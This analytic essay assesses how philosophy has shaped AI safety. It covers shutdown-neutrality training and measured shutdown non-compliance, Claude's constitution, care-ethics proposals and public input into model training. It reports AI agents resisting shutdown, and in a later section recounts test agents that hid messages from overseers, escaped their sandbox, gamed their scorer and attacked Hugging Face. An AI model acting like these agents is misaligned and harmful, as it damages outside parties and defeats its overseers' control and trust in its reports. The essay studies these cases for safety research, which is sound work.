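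λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

In this formula, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible lengths, a is how many times the agent has already chosen its current length, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent has chosen a short run ten times in a row, then choosing short again in the eleventh run multiplies its reward by about 0.59, while choosing long multiplies it by about 1.69. The agent gains by varying its choices, but it can't alternate because it can't see or remember its earlier runs. Its best policy is to choose between the two lengths with equal probability and then collect as much as it can.

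Thornley and colleagues first tried this on very simple agents, each of which learned a single grid. The agents became neutral between lengths and didn't need many more runs than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins well. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the habit carries over to new situations. They trained agents on 976 grids, none larger than five squares by five, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and then tested them on 200 grids the agents had never seen. They also trained a language model on 400 written descriptions of similar choices. In one example, the model could reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button or a coin worth 4 after pressing it.

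| Measure | PPO agents | A2C agents | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Neutrality | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length is, from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length to 1 for an even split between two. An agent that split its choices 79 to 21 would score about 0.75. On usefulness, the PPO agents beat agents with ordinary rewards by 11%, and the A2C agents beat them by 18%. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept their agents from learning the training grids too closely.

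*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later version of this work, comes closer to the real problem. It describes a test in which two language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. After DReST training, Qwen's average probability of paying was 0.30 instead of 0.62, and Llama's was 0.23 instead of 0.42. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. The improvement is large, but a neutral agent in Thornley's theory never pays, so a model that pays 30% of the time is still far from neutral.

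These experiments use very simple settings. An agent on a five-by-five grid has no concept of shutdown, and picking from a list of five options is very different from running a company's servers while somebody tries to shut the model down. Cullen and colleagues regard larger and more realistic tests as a priority. Their team is mostly academic, so adoption by an AI company would be better evidence that the idea has influenced the industry.

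Thorstad objects that the method makes agents worse at their jobs. In the example with two coins, an ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 4, while a neutral agent gets 3 on average. If the more distant coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral one 51. Both agents would still score 1.0 for usefulness, because usefulness is measured for a given length of run. Cullen and colleagues concede that counting coins would fit the ordinary meaning of "useful" better, but say that an agent that scored well on that measure would have to prefer longer runs. The loss may matter less outside the grid than in the example, since people can decide for themselves to keep a useful agent running, but nobody has measured it there. Thorstad thinks researchers should know how strongly agents resist shutdown before they accept the loss.

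Thornley has since helped to measure that resistance. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a request to stop into records of agents at work and gives the agent a way to check that the request is genuine. In 63,000 tests of seven recent models, the overall rate of non-compliance was between 0.8% and 3.6%, depending on the set of tasks, and the highest rate for a single model was 11.7%. Researchers could run the same test before and after DReST training, which would provide much more evidence about the method than the experiments with coins do.

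### Population ethics and formal epistemology

Population ethics has had much less effect on how researchers build models. It helped persuade some donors and researchers that extinction deserved their attention, and so affected how many people work on AI safety. But an engineer who wants to stop a model from cheating on its tests needs the same techniques whether or not possible future people matter morally. Thornley, who came to AI from population ethics, needed decision theory to write about shutting down AI systems.

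Formal epistemology connects more closely with engineering through forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. One way to score her is to square the difference between her stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If she thinks an event is 70% likely and says so, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100%, she expects 0.3. Her expected score is lowest when she states the probability she believes.

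Philosophers have used scoring rules such as the Brier score to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability. AI researchers use related measures to check whether a model is as accurate as it is confident. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated before the training that turned it into an assistant, and less so afterwards. But philosophers and engineers both borrowed the Brier score from meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950.

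### Philosophy's share of the field

In one dataset of 323 AI safety events from 2005 to June 2026, foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. This drop in share does not necessarily mean that philosophical work declined. The earlier figure is six of nine events over nine years, and the later one is about five of 82, excluding grants and investments, over two and a half years. Foundations and strategy may therefore have become busier while the rest of the field grew much faster.

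Even that is uncertain, because the compiler searched recent years far more thoroughly and warns that the counts reflect what the dataset recorded rather than what happened. The category is also a poor match for formal philosophy. It includes forecasting and general thinking about global risks, and an experiment that tests a philosopher's idea could easily count as technical safety instead.

The move towards experiments was real, though. Roytburg and Miller date the practical research agenda to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper in which machine learning researchers turned philosophers' worries into five engineering problems. These were avoiding harmful side effects, preventing reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task), supervising work that people can't fully check, exploring safely, and coping with unfamiliar conditions. For example, the researchers considered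 how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase, whereas Nick Bostrom had imagined a machine that turned the world into paperclips.

Philosophers therefore had considerable influence on which problems engineers studied, but rather little on how they tried to solve them. None of the five problems depends on the theorem about expected utility. Most of this influence also came before the large grants for academic philosophy, since Open Philanthropy made its first award to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) in 2018. Of the later work, Thornley's has the clearest path from a grant to an experiment. He wrote his paper on coherence theorems as a fellow of the Center for AI Safety, and GPI issued working papers on his proof and on his and his colleagues' first training experiments. One philosopher's project is a small result for $17.6 million, but most of that money was for other subjects.

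### The philosophy in Claude's constitution

Philosophers have probably had their most direct effect on a commercial AI system through a document with almost no formal philosophy. Amanda Askell, the main author, and Carlsmith wrote much of Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution* (2026), which describes the values and character the company wants its chatbot to have. Several Claude models also contributed. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the text is a crucial part of training and directly shapes how the model behaves. In *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, Nolan (2026) described it as a move away from training the model on a simple list of rules.

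Askell and Joe Carlsmith both know the formal literature well. Askell wrote her doctoral thesis on infinite ethics, which compares worlds containing infinitely many people, and Carlsmith is known for a long report that estimates the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying probabilities. Yet the constitution uses language closer to Aristotle's, such as "virtue" and "wisdom", and doesn't give Claude a utility function to maximise. Anthropic explains that Claude learned from human writing and will probably reason with human concepts by default. In the document, Anthropic generally favours good judgment over fixed rules, and puts more weight on whether Claude acts well than on which ethical theory is true.

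It also suggests asking what a conscientious professional would do in Claude's position. This resembles Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' idea of aligning a system with the standards of its role, but they wanted everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate those standards, whereas here a company wrote them.

Other parts of the constitution draw more on other moral theories. It lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Moral philosophers call such rules side constraints: Claude must not do these things itself, but it doesn't have to minimise how often others do them. The constitution also recommends the golden rule and John Rawls's veil of ignorance as aids to thinking. It defends human oversight partly as insurance in case training has gone wrong, which is an informal expected-value argument. Analytic philosophers would recognise almost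 all of this, ethicists more readily than decision theorists.

Anthropic and Thornley approach shutdown differently. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to stop or retrain it, lets it object openly, and gives reasons it hopes Claude will accept. Thornley's method, if it works, would not need the agent to care about the reasons. Anthropic admits that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and Thornley is trying to make agents safe even when their training has failed in that way.

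## Whether the other traditions can guide technical alignment

Philosophers outside the formal tradition have given AI developers plenty of advice, but much of it is hard to act on. The advice to respect human relationships, for example, is too vague for a developer to follow, whereas she can follow a rule that a companion chatbot must never discourage its users from seeing friends. Guidance is usable if it changes what developers train or specify a system to do, how they evaluate it, who makes decisions about it, or whether anyone builds it.

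For the chatbot that kept the widow Ruth company, the rule about friends would change the specification, checking whether users still ring their friends after three months would change the evaluation, and giving users a vote on updates would change who decides. The council might also decide to pay for visitors instead. None of these changes requires a formula. Usable advice can still be bad, so it also matters whether anyone has tried it and compared the results with an alternative.

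### Pengi and critical technical practice

Philip Agre and David Chapman, graduate students at MIT in the 1980s, built working software based on Heidegger's ideas. Most AI researchers then thought that an intelligent agent should keep a model of the world, search for a series of actions that would reach its goal, and carry them out. The search grows quickly as plans get longer. With five possible moves at each step, there are nearly ten million ten-step plans, and even the best can become useless if something unexpected happens at the second step.

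Agre and Chapman thought that people mostly improvise. Dreyfus had brought Heidegger to AI researchers' attention, and Agre and Chapman took from Heidegger the idea that people ordinarily deal with a thing through its role in an activity. A carpenter uses a hammer to drive nails and rarely thinks of it as an object with a weight and a location.

Agre and Chapman's program, Pengi (1987), played an arcade game called Pengo. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees try to sting it, and can kick blocks into the bees. Pengi kept track of a few things by their roles, such as "the bee I am chasing" and "the block I am about to kick", whereas a conventional program would have labelled and tracked every block and bee. They called Pengi's method deictic representation, after the linguists' term for words such as "this" and "here", which refer to different things in different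 situations.

On each cycle, Pengi's simulated visual system placed a handful of markers on the screen and ran simple checks, such as whether the path between a block and a bee was clear. The results went to a network of logic gates, which proposed an action. Other gates settled conflicts, so running away from a nearby bee took priority over lining up a kick. Pengi had no plan, though it seemed to have one when it went round behind a block to get a shot at a bee. The same gates worked for every bee because they never referred to a particular one.

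Agre later called his general method "critical technical practice". The researcher identifies the metaphor that organises a technical field, asks what it leads people to neglect, and builds something centred on that. In AI, the metaphor was a mind that thinks first and then acts on the world outside, which led researchers to neglect how much help people get from their surroundings.

This work faded for good technical reasons. Agre and Chapman had wired Pengi by hand for one game, and Dreyfus complained in 2007 that it involved no skill or learning. When Steven Whitehead and Dana Ballard tried to make agents learn with similar representations in 1991, they found that two situations could look identical to the agent but call for different actions. Rodney Brooks, at the same MIT laboratory as Agre and Chapman, was meanwhile building robots that also had no central model of the world. He acknowledged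 the resemblance to Heidegger but said his reasons were purely engineering ones, so engineers could evidently reach similar designs without the philosophy. Agre and Chapman both left AI in the 1990s. Designers who study how people use computers continued critical technical practice, but few AI researchers took it up.

Pengi clearly meets the first part of the test, since a philosophical idea determined what the program represented. But it was about skilled action and did not address how to keep an AI system under human control.

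### Winograd and Flores's office software

In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores argued that computers should help people work together rather than imitate their thinking. They combined Heidegger with an idea from the analytic philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, that speaking is often a way of acting, as when somebody takes on a commitment by saying "I promise."

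Flores turned this into an email program called The Coordinator. Suppose a manager asks a colleague for a report by Friday and labels her message a request. The colleague can promise to write it, decline, or offer it for Monday instead. The program keeps the conversation open until the colleague says the report is done and the manager says she is satisfied. It can also list overdue promises.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objected in the 1990s that these labels were a form of discipline. An employee who replies "I'll see what I can do" may have a good reason to be vague, and a program that requires a yes or no doesn't allow that. Many users reportedly ignored the labels and treated the program as ordinary email. Winograd and Flores had used philosophy to change what software did, but the employees whose promises the program tracked had little say in whether their office adopted it.

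### The 6-Pack of Care

Civic AI is the most ambitious attempt to turn feminist ethics into a design for AI. Audrey Tang leads it with Caroline Green, a social care specialist and director of research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. They call their six principles the "6-Pack of Care". The institute's *Civic AI* page connects the first five to Tronto's phases of care and adds the sixth as a capstone. The project proposes one main measure for each principle.

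| Principle | Tronto's phase | What it asks of designers | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Caring about | Find out who is affected before optimising anything | Which affected groups are still missing from the record |
| Responsibility | Caring for | Make enforceable promises with named owners | Share of promises kept on their published terms |
| Competence | Care-giving | Make decisions people can inspect, and limit the damage from mistakes | Share of audited decisions that stay within limits and leave a usable record |
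| Responsiveness | Care-receiving | Let people who are harmed contest the result and get it repaired | Whether they trust the system more after a failure and a repair |
| Solidarity | Caring with | Let people leave with their data, and help groups cooperate | Whether different groups take part in shared decisions and endorse them |
| Symbiosis | None | Keep the system local, limited and replaceable | Whether it could hand over or shut down on schedule without disruption |

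The principles lose some of their meaning when Civic AI adapts them. In Tronto's fifth phase, citizens share caring work fairly, whereas solidarity in Civic AI is largely about open standards and the freedom to switch providers, which would do little for an underpaid care assistant.

The proposed architecture consists of many small AI systems, each serving a school, a clinic or a neighbourhood. Tang and Green call such a system a *kami*, after the spirits of particular places in Japanese tradition. Its operator would sign an "engagement contract" and put money in escrow, which the operator would forfeit for breaking its promises. Citizens would set the system's limits slowly, in assemblies. The system could then act at machine speed within those limits, and automatic "circuit breakers" would trip if it crossed one. Civic AI also turns two familiar criticisms of care ethics into safety features,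 recasting parochialism as limited scope and the carer's tendency to efface herself as willingness to be switched off.

A capable language model keeps its other abilities when a clinic gives it a local job. Civic AI accepts that the safety properties need deliberate engineering, but it doesn't explain how to train a system to accept shutdown, which is the problem Thornley works on.

The measure for symbiosis is the most useful part. It would have caught the problem at the hospital whose doctors could no longer work out drug doses without an AI system. Civic AI suggests rehearsing the handover, so the hospital could have staff calculate doses by hand for a day every few months and count the errors. Engineers could think of such a drill without care ethics, but most formal work on shutdown is about whether the machine would resist, rather than whether people could cope without it, which this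 measure tests.

The measure for responsiveness looks riskier, because a chatbot that apologises charmingly might win more trust after a mistake without fixing anything. Ruth would be especially easy to win over. Civic AI lists supporting measures that would help, such as how often the same harm recurs within 90 days. Each community decides what score is good enough, because the project's founders worry that people will game any score they try to maximise. The list does not yet come with any results.

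*6-Pack of Care* (Tang and Green, 2025) also suggests that a representative group of citizens could agree on what an AI system should and shouldn't do. Vendors could then add the result to their model specifications, which several AI companies publish to describe how their models should behave. Developers would turn the specification and the citizens' deliberations into training data. This would change both the training target and who chooses it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents the approach as a complement to existing safety methods and not as a finished framework.

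### Taiwan's assembly and its scam advertisements

The main evidence for Civic AI comes from Taiwan, where criminals were using faked videos of trusted public figures to sell bogus investments. In Tang's account, officials texted 200,000 people at random and chose 447 by lottery to match the population. These participants deliberated online in 44 rooms, while AI transcribed and summarised their discussions. Tang reports that 85% endorsed the main package of recommendations and that scam advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year.

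The assembly took place on 23 March 2024, but its subject was broader than scams. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a discussion of how to use AI against false information, deepfakes and forged media. The lab helped run the event, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which Tang then headed, commissioned it, so neither is an independent source.

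The 85% figure has a basis in the ministry's survey of participants. A Japanese wiki page, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, quotes results for two statements. After deliberating, 85.3% agreed that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for the integrity of information, and 85.5% wanted substantial fines for platforms that damaged it by misusing AI. The share who agreed with both could be from about 71% to 85%. Before deliberation, support was higher, at 88.5% and 89.9%. At least on these two points, discussion didn't create the agreement but made people slightly more cautious about measures they already wanted.

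The 94% figure comes from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which gave it to Reuters, along with a 96% fall in investment scams, for an investigation that Carrier Management (2025) reprinted. The decline has continued, according to the ministry's *United Against Fraud* (2026). The ministry's scans found 38,139 impersonation advertisements in the worst week of 2024 and about 670 a week in June 2026, a fall of 98%. Measuring from the worst week exaggerates the fall, but a drop that large is probably real. Civic AI's claim that Taiwan "eliminated" these advertisements is still an exaggeration.

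Other evidence is less favorable. In Meta's internal tests, which Reuters saw, scam advertisements immediately fell by at most 29% in the places that required advertiser verification. Both figures could be right, since Meta measured the immediate effect of one rule and the ministry measured everything that changed over a year. Taiwan News reports that Facebook removed more than 38,000 scam advertisements in Taiwan in the first quarter of 2025, or about 2,900 a week, and that police described an "endless loop" of finding them and asking for their removal. In Japan, Meta had also learned to search its public advertisement library as regulators did and delete the scams they were likely to find. Reuters doesn't name Taiwan among the places where Meta used this tactic, but the tactic is a reason to want a count that doesn't depend on searching the platforms.

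It is even harder to credit the assembly with the decline. Tang says it happened "because we gave people a voice" and not because anyone built a smarter filter. But the ministry did build an AI system to scan advertisements, and credits it alongside a reporting website and stricter rules. Taiwan had already passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify people advertising financial products. The broader fraud law took effect on 31 July 2024 (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms*, 2024). Regulators then threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied.

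The assembly may well have helped politically by showing legislators that the public would support tough rules. But some of the harm moved to other countries, where Meta's systems showed the blocked advertisements to people who weren't represented in the 44 rooms. The episode is also evidence about regulating a company, but not about whether a *kami* would behave well.

### What alignment researchers mean by "values"

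*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. It also found that 82% treated preferences as a substitute for values, and 91% didn't specify whose values were meant. Only 3% gave a "thick" account, the paper's term for one that describes values within the life of a particular society, as an anthropologist might.

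Some of this follows from how the researchers chose the papers. They started from four well-known papers about training models on human comparisons or feedback and collected others that cited them, so it isn't surprising that most of the sample used preferences. The researchers also disagreed about the subtler questions. Pairs of readers agreed on whether a paper's account was thick or thin only 52.8% of the time, and on whether it treated values as fixed or changing 51% of the time. The study puts average agreement at around 85%, but the rates in its own table average about 70%. Readers agreed about preferences 85.5% of the time, so that finding is more reliable than the one about thickness.

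A separate review supports the general complaint. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) studied 172 papers and found definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow", even though the reviewers had favoured papers that tried to define the term. The reviewers define alignment as a continuing process between people and machines, which is close to what Tang and Green want.

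Smart and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to examine the conversations in preference datasets. They say many of these are nonsensical and ask raters to choose the less absurd of two answers. They propose no new training method or score. Developers could also report who the raters were. Only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of people whose judgments they used. Companies could disclose this immediately, which would tell buyers whose opinions the term "human values" referred to, for instance those of 40 contractors.

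In a 2025 paper on "thick models of value", Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Ryan Lowe and others draw on Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher in the hermeneutic tradition, who distinguished wanting something from judging whether that want is worthy. Suppose a man would enjoy humiliating a colleague but decides it would be petty. Preference data would record that he kept quiet, while a thick model would also record why, so an AI system advising him about an argument with his brother could apply the same standard.

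Edelman, Lowe and Oliver Klingefjord had already tried part of this in 2024, with money from OpenAI. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how a model should answer three divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It summarized each person's answers as a value, a short description of what that person thought worth paying attention to. Other participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another had become wiser, and the researchers combined these judgments into a map that a developer could use as a training target. About 89% of participants thought the map was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. This result is encouraging for the procedure, but it doesn't show that a model trained on the map would give better advice.

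### Public input into training

The clearest case of the public changing a model's training came from a company. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and voted on one another's. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution" and trained a model to judge its own answers by it. They trained a second model on Anthropic's own constitution for comparison.

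The two documents shared about half their ideas. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's document showed less bias on a standard set of questions about nine kinds of stereotype. The method, called Collective Constitutional AI, therefore had a training target, a measure and a baseline. The experiment took up a demand that critical theorists and feminists often make, that the people affected should help to set the rules, though none of it came from Heidegger or care ethics.

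Its effect on products was small. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the public version, about respecting people with disabilities, to the constitution it used for Claude 3. Anthropic's own staff wrote most of the longer 2026 constitution. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and made some changes to its model specification where respondents disagreed with it. In both cases the company asked the questions and decided which answers to accept.

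Critical theory did influence a training experiment, through Jürgen Habermas, a later member of the Frankfurt School. He held that a rule is legitimate only if everyone affected could accept it in free and equal discussion. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind described a "Habermas Machine", which reads the opinions of a small group and drafts a statement they might all accept. One model writes several drafts, another predicts how each person would rank them, and a simulated vote picks the winner. The machine then revises the winning draft in response to the members' criticisms. British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

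That is a real comparison with a baseline, though Habermas might not have considered it a discussion. The participants wrote to a machine instead of arguing with one another, and the machine relied on predicted preferences, which many critics of alignment dislike. Tang has since reported that, on a platform called Habermolt, 85% of a group of AI agents representing people's views converged on democratic processes for aligning AI.

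### Face recognition and the decision not to build

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of face-analysis software is the best evidence on the last part of the test. It first changed how the software was evaluated, because companies now had to answer for their error rates on darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions in 2018, Microsoft's error rate for this group had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% and IBM's from 34.7% to 17%. Amazon, which the first study hadn't covered, had a rate of 31.4%.

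Companies then had to confront Birhane's question about what such a system is for. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its software. The protests probably influenced these decisions more than the research did, but the research had given companies and legislators specific findings to act on.

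### Objectives, metrics and baselines

Some engineers object that most of these proposals lack a clear objective, a way to measure success and a comparison with what developers already do. In the table, "done" means someone has put the idea into a working system or a real decision, and "proposed" means someone has described how to do so.

| Proposal | Training or specification | Evaluation | Who decides | Whether to build |
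|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pengi | Done, for a game | No | No | No |
| The Coordinator | Done, for office software | No | No | No |
| Civic AI | Proposed | Proposed | Done for policy on advertising, proposed for AI | Proposed |
| Smart and colleagues' review | No | Proposed | Proposed | No |
| Thick models of value | Proposed | No | Tried with 500 people | No |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Done | Used existing tests | Done once, under company control | No |
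| Audits of face analysis | Done by the companies in response | Done | No | Done in part |

Civic AI's last entry is based on Tang's view that the six principles are a minimum standard, so a system that fails any of them isn't ready for public use. A council could apply that rule when buying software.

The sceptics are right about the evidence. Only Collective Constitutional AI, the audits and the Habermas Machine produced measured comparisons, and none of them dealt with a system that deceives its developers or resists shutdown. This work offers very little help to a safety researcher who has to decide this month how to detect a deceptive model.

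Defenders reply that anyone who demands a metric has already accepted the engineers' view of the problem. If values are as complex as Smart and colleagues think, a single score will leave out most of what matters, and developers will then optimise the score. Agre had a similar problem at MIT, where his colleagues would listen to a criticism of planning only if it came with a program that worked better. To write such a program, he had to accept many of their assumptions.

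This reply works against the demand for one number, but much less well against the request to say what would be different if the advice were followed. Anyone can see, for example, whether an employer pays home-care aides to meet, as Tronto wants. Ruth could likewise have a right to refuse the chatbot without losing her home help, which could be enforced without measuring her wellbeing. The reply also doesn't work for claims that are already quantitative. If Tang offers a 94% fall in scams as evidence for deliberation, it is reasonable to ask what would have happened without the assembly.

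### Whether money explains the lack of results

Small experiments in this area don't cost much. A researcher could pay 500 people who receive care £30 each, or £15,000 in total, to help write a specification for a companion chatbot. For perhaps a few thousand pounds more, she could train one small open-weight model on the specification and another on ordinary ratings. A different group could then use both without knowing which was which, and their friends and relatives could report whether the users still called them. The trial might cost less than one fellow's $60,000 stipend at the Center for AI Safety.

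Some money for such work also exists. OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic input gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, and the British government has put £15 million into an alignment project. The six people who wrote the 2026 paper on values did not test an alternative. Three of them work at Google or Google DeepMind, so a shortage of computing power is probably not the reason.

Funding doesn't guarantee results either. The well-funded Global Priorities Institute's clearest contribution to engineering was Thornley's work on shutdown, which is still at an early stage. The institute had other aims, but the critical traditions aren't very far behind it in their contributions to engineering.

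The other traditions seem to lack people who can do both the philosophy and the technical work. Agre and Chapman could build Pengi because they were trained programmers who spent years reading philosophy on a graduate student's salary. A care ethicist who wanted to learn how to train models, or an engineer who wanted to read Tronto properly, would need similar paid time to study. Neither Humanity AI's current grants nor the Center for AI Safety's latest fellowship would pay for that.

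## Which accounts of AI danger have fitted events

Philosophers may have been right about what would go wrong with AI even if they can't tell engineers what to build. By the end of 2026 there had been enough incidents, abandoned promises and experiments to compare with what each tradition had led people to expect. Each tradition was mostly right about the part of the problem it had always studied, but none foresaw the worst incident in much detail.

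Hindsight makes every account look better than it was. A fair comparison requires an expectation published before the event and an estimate of how likely the event would have been if the account were wrong. If one theory had given a 60% chance that AI agents would attack an outside company by the end of 2026, and its rival had given 20%, such an attack would triple the odds in favour of the first theory. But Nick Bostrom and Karl Marx gave no probabilities, so anyone who scores them now has to guess. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* is by one of the three people who investigated that attack, so it is too generous to say that a book from 2014 predicted it.

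### Agents that attacked Hugging Face

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to acquire resources and protect itself. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak, earns people's trust, and turns on them once they can't stop it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described a more modest danger, reward hacking, in which a system cheats to score well.

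In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software inside closed environments. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave one another messages, got onto the internet and, without any human telling them to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

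The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Many had been given impossible tasks and were trying to make failure look like success. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. The investigators also had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing more than one motive per agent.

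| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, two thirds of the agents sought the kind of general-purpose access that Bostrom expected. OpenAI likewise reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected whatever might be "instrumentally useful" to the group. But that phrase comes from the theory, and people who know a theory are quicker to notice behavior that fits it.

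Other behaviour fits Bostrom less well. Some agents ran experiments that ruined their own chances of passing, because the results would help the other agents. Bostrom allowed that an AI might not value its survival for its own sake, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows how little we can predict from his theory without specifying the AI's goal. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and there was no treacherous turn after a long period of good behaviour. Most of them also gained nothing by the attack, because they already had the correct answer and OpenAI's scorer, unlike the published version they had read about, didn't check how they had got it.

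The agents didn't behave much like the single, consistent maximiser in the coherence arguments either. OpenAI describes agents getting in one another's way and picking up goals from strangers. One hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The 2016 paper on reward hacking seems to best explain why the agents began, but it doesn't explain why so many joined a collective effort.

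OpenAI's conduct, rather than the agents' goals, explains much of what happened. The test had 898 tasks, and the 198 that no model had ever solved made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI ran the test without many of the protections it gives customers. When it later repeated the exercise with its public product's instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. An internal team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand the importance of these warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

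### Broken pledges and voluntary pauses

Marx wrote in *Capital* (1867) that competition compels each employer to act as he does, whatever his character. On this view, AI companies will give up safety promises when a rival threatens to overtake them, however sincere their founders are. Gebru and Torres argued in 2024 that talk of safety helps companies evade accountability.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change clearly fits the critics' account, because the company made its restraint depend on the competition.

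AI company employees have described the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 also looks like something a critical theorist would have expected. (President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.) Six companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise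 it. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is weaker evidence than the abandoned pledge, because a government that disliked regulation might have produced the same document even if the companies had wanted binding rules.

Like critical theorists, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman expected competition to erode safety. In 2013 they published a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a reason to skimp on precautions to finish first, and adding teams can make a disaster more likely. Anthropic's change of policy therefore supports both accounts and gives little reason to prefer either. But in the model the race is a coordination problem that better agreements could solve, whereas a Marxist would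 expect AI companies' owners to resist any agreement that seriously threatened their profits.

The companies' pauses are the main evidence on the other side. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it planned to release. At the end of August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October and that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Both pauses followed incidents, so a company concerned only about its reputation might also have paused.

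Anthropic's later delay is harder to dismiss. In September, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that AI development needed to slow down. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Smaller-scale research continued. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that federal legislation was needed because voluntary measures weren't enough. The announcement came 11 days after a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion. A critic may conclude that Anthropic could easily afford to wait, but a company would normally avoid upsetting new shareholders.

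These pauses count against the claim by Loi and colleagues in 2025 that worrying about catastrophe costs companies nothing in the near term. They don't show that a company would still hold back if a rival seriously threatened it. Six weeks is short, and Anthropic chose both the length and the conditions for restarting. But if critics treat every abandoned pledge as proof of their view and dismiss every pause as publicity, nothing a company does could count against that view. They could avoid this by saying in advance what they would accept as real restraint, such as a six-month pause while a competitor kept training.

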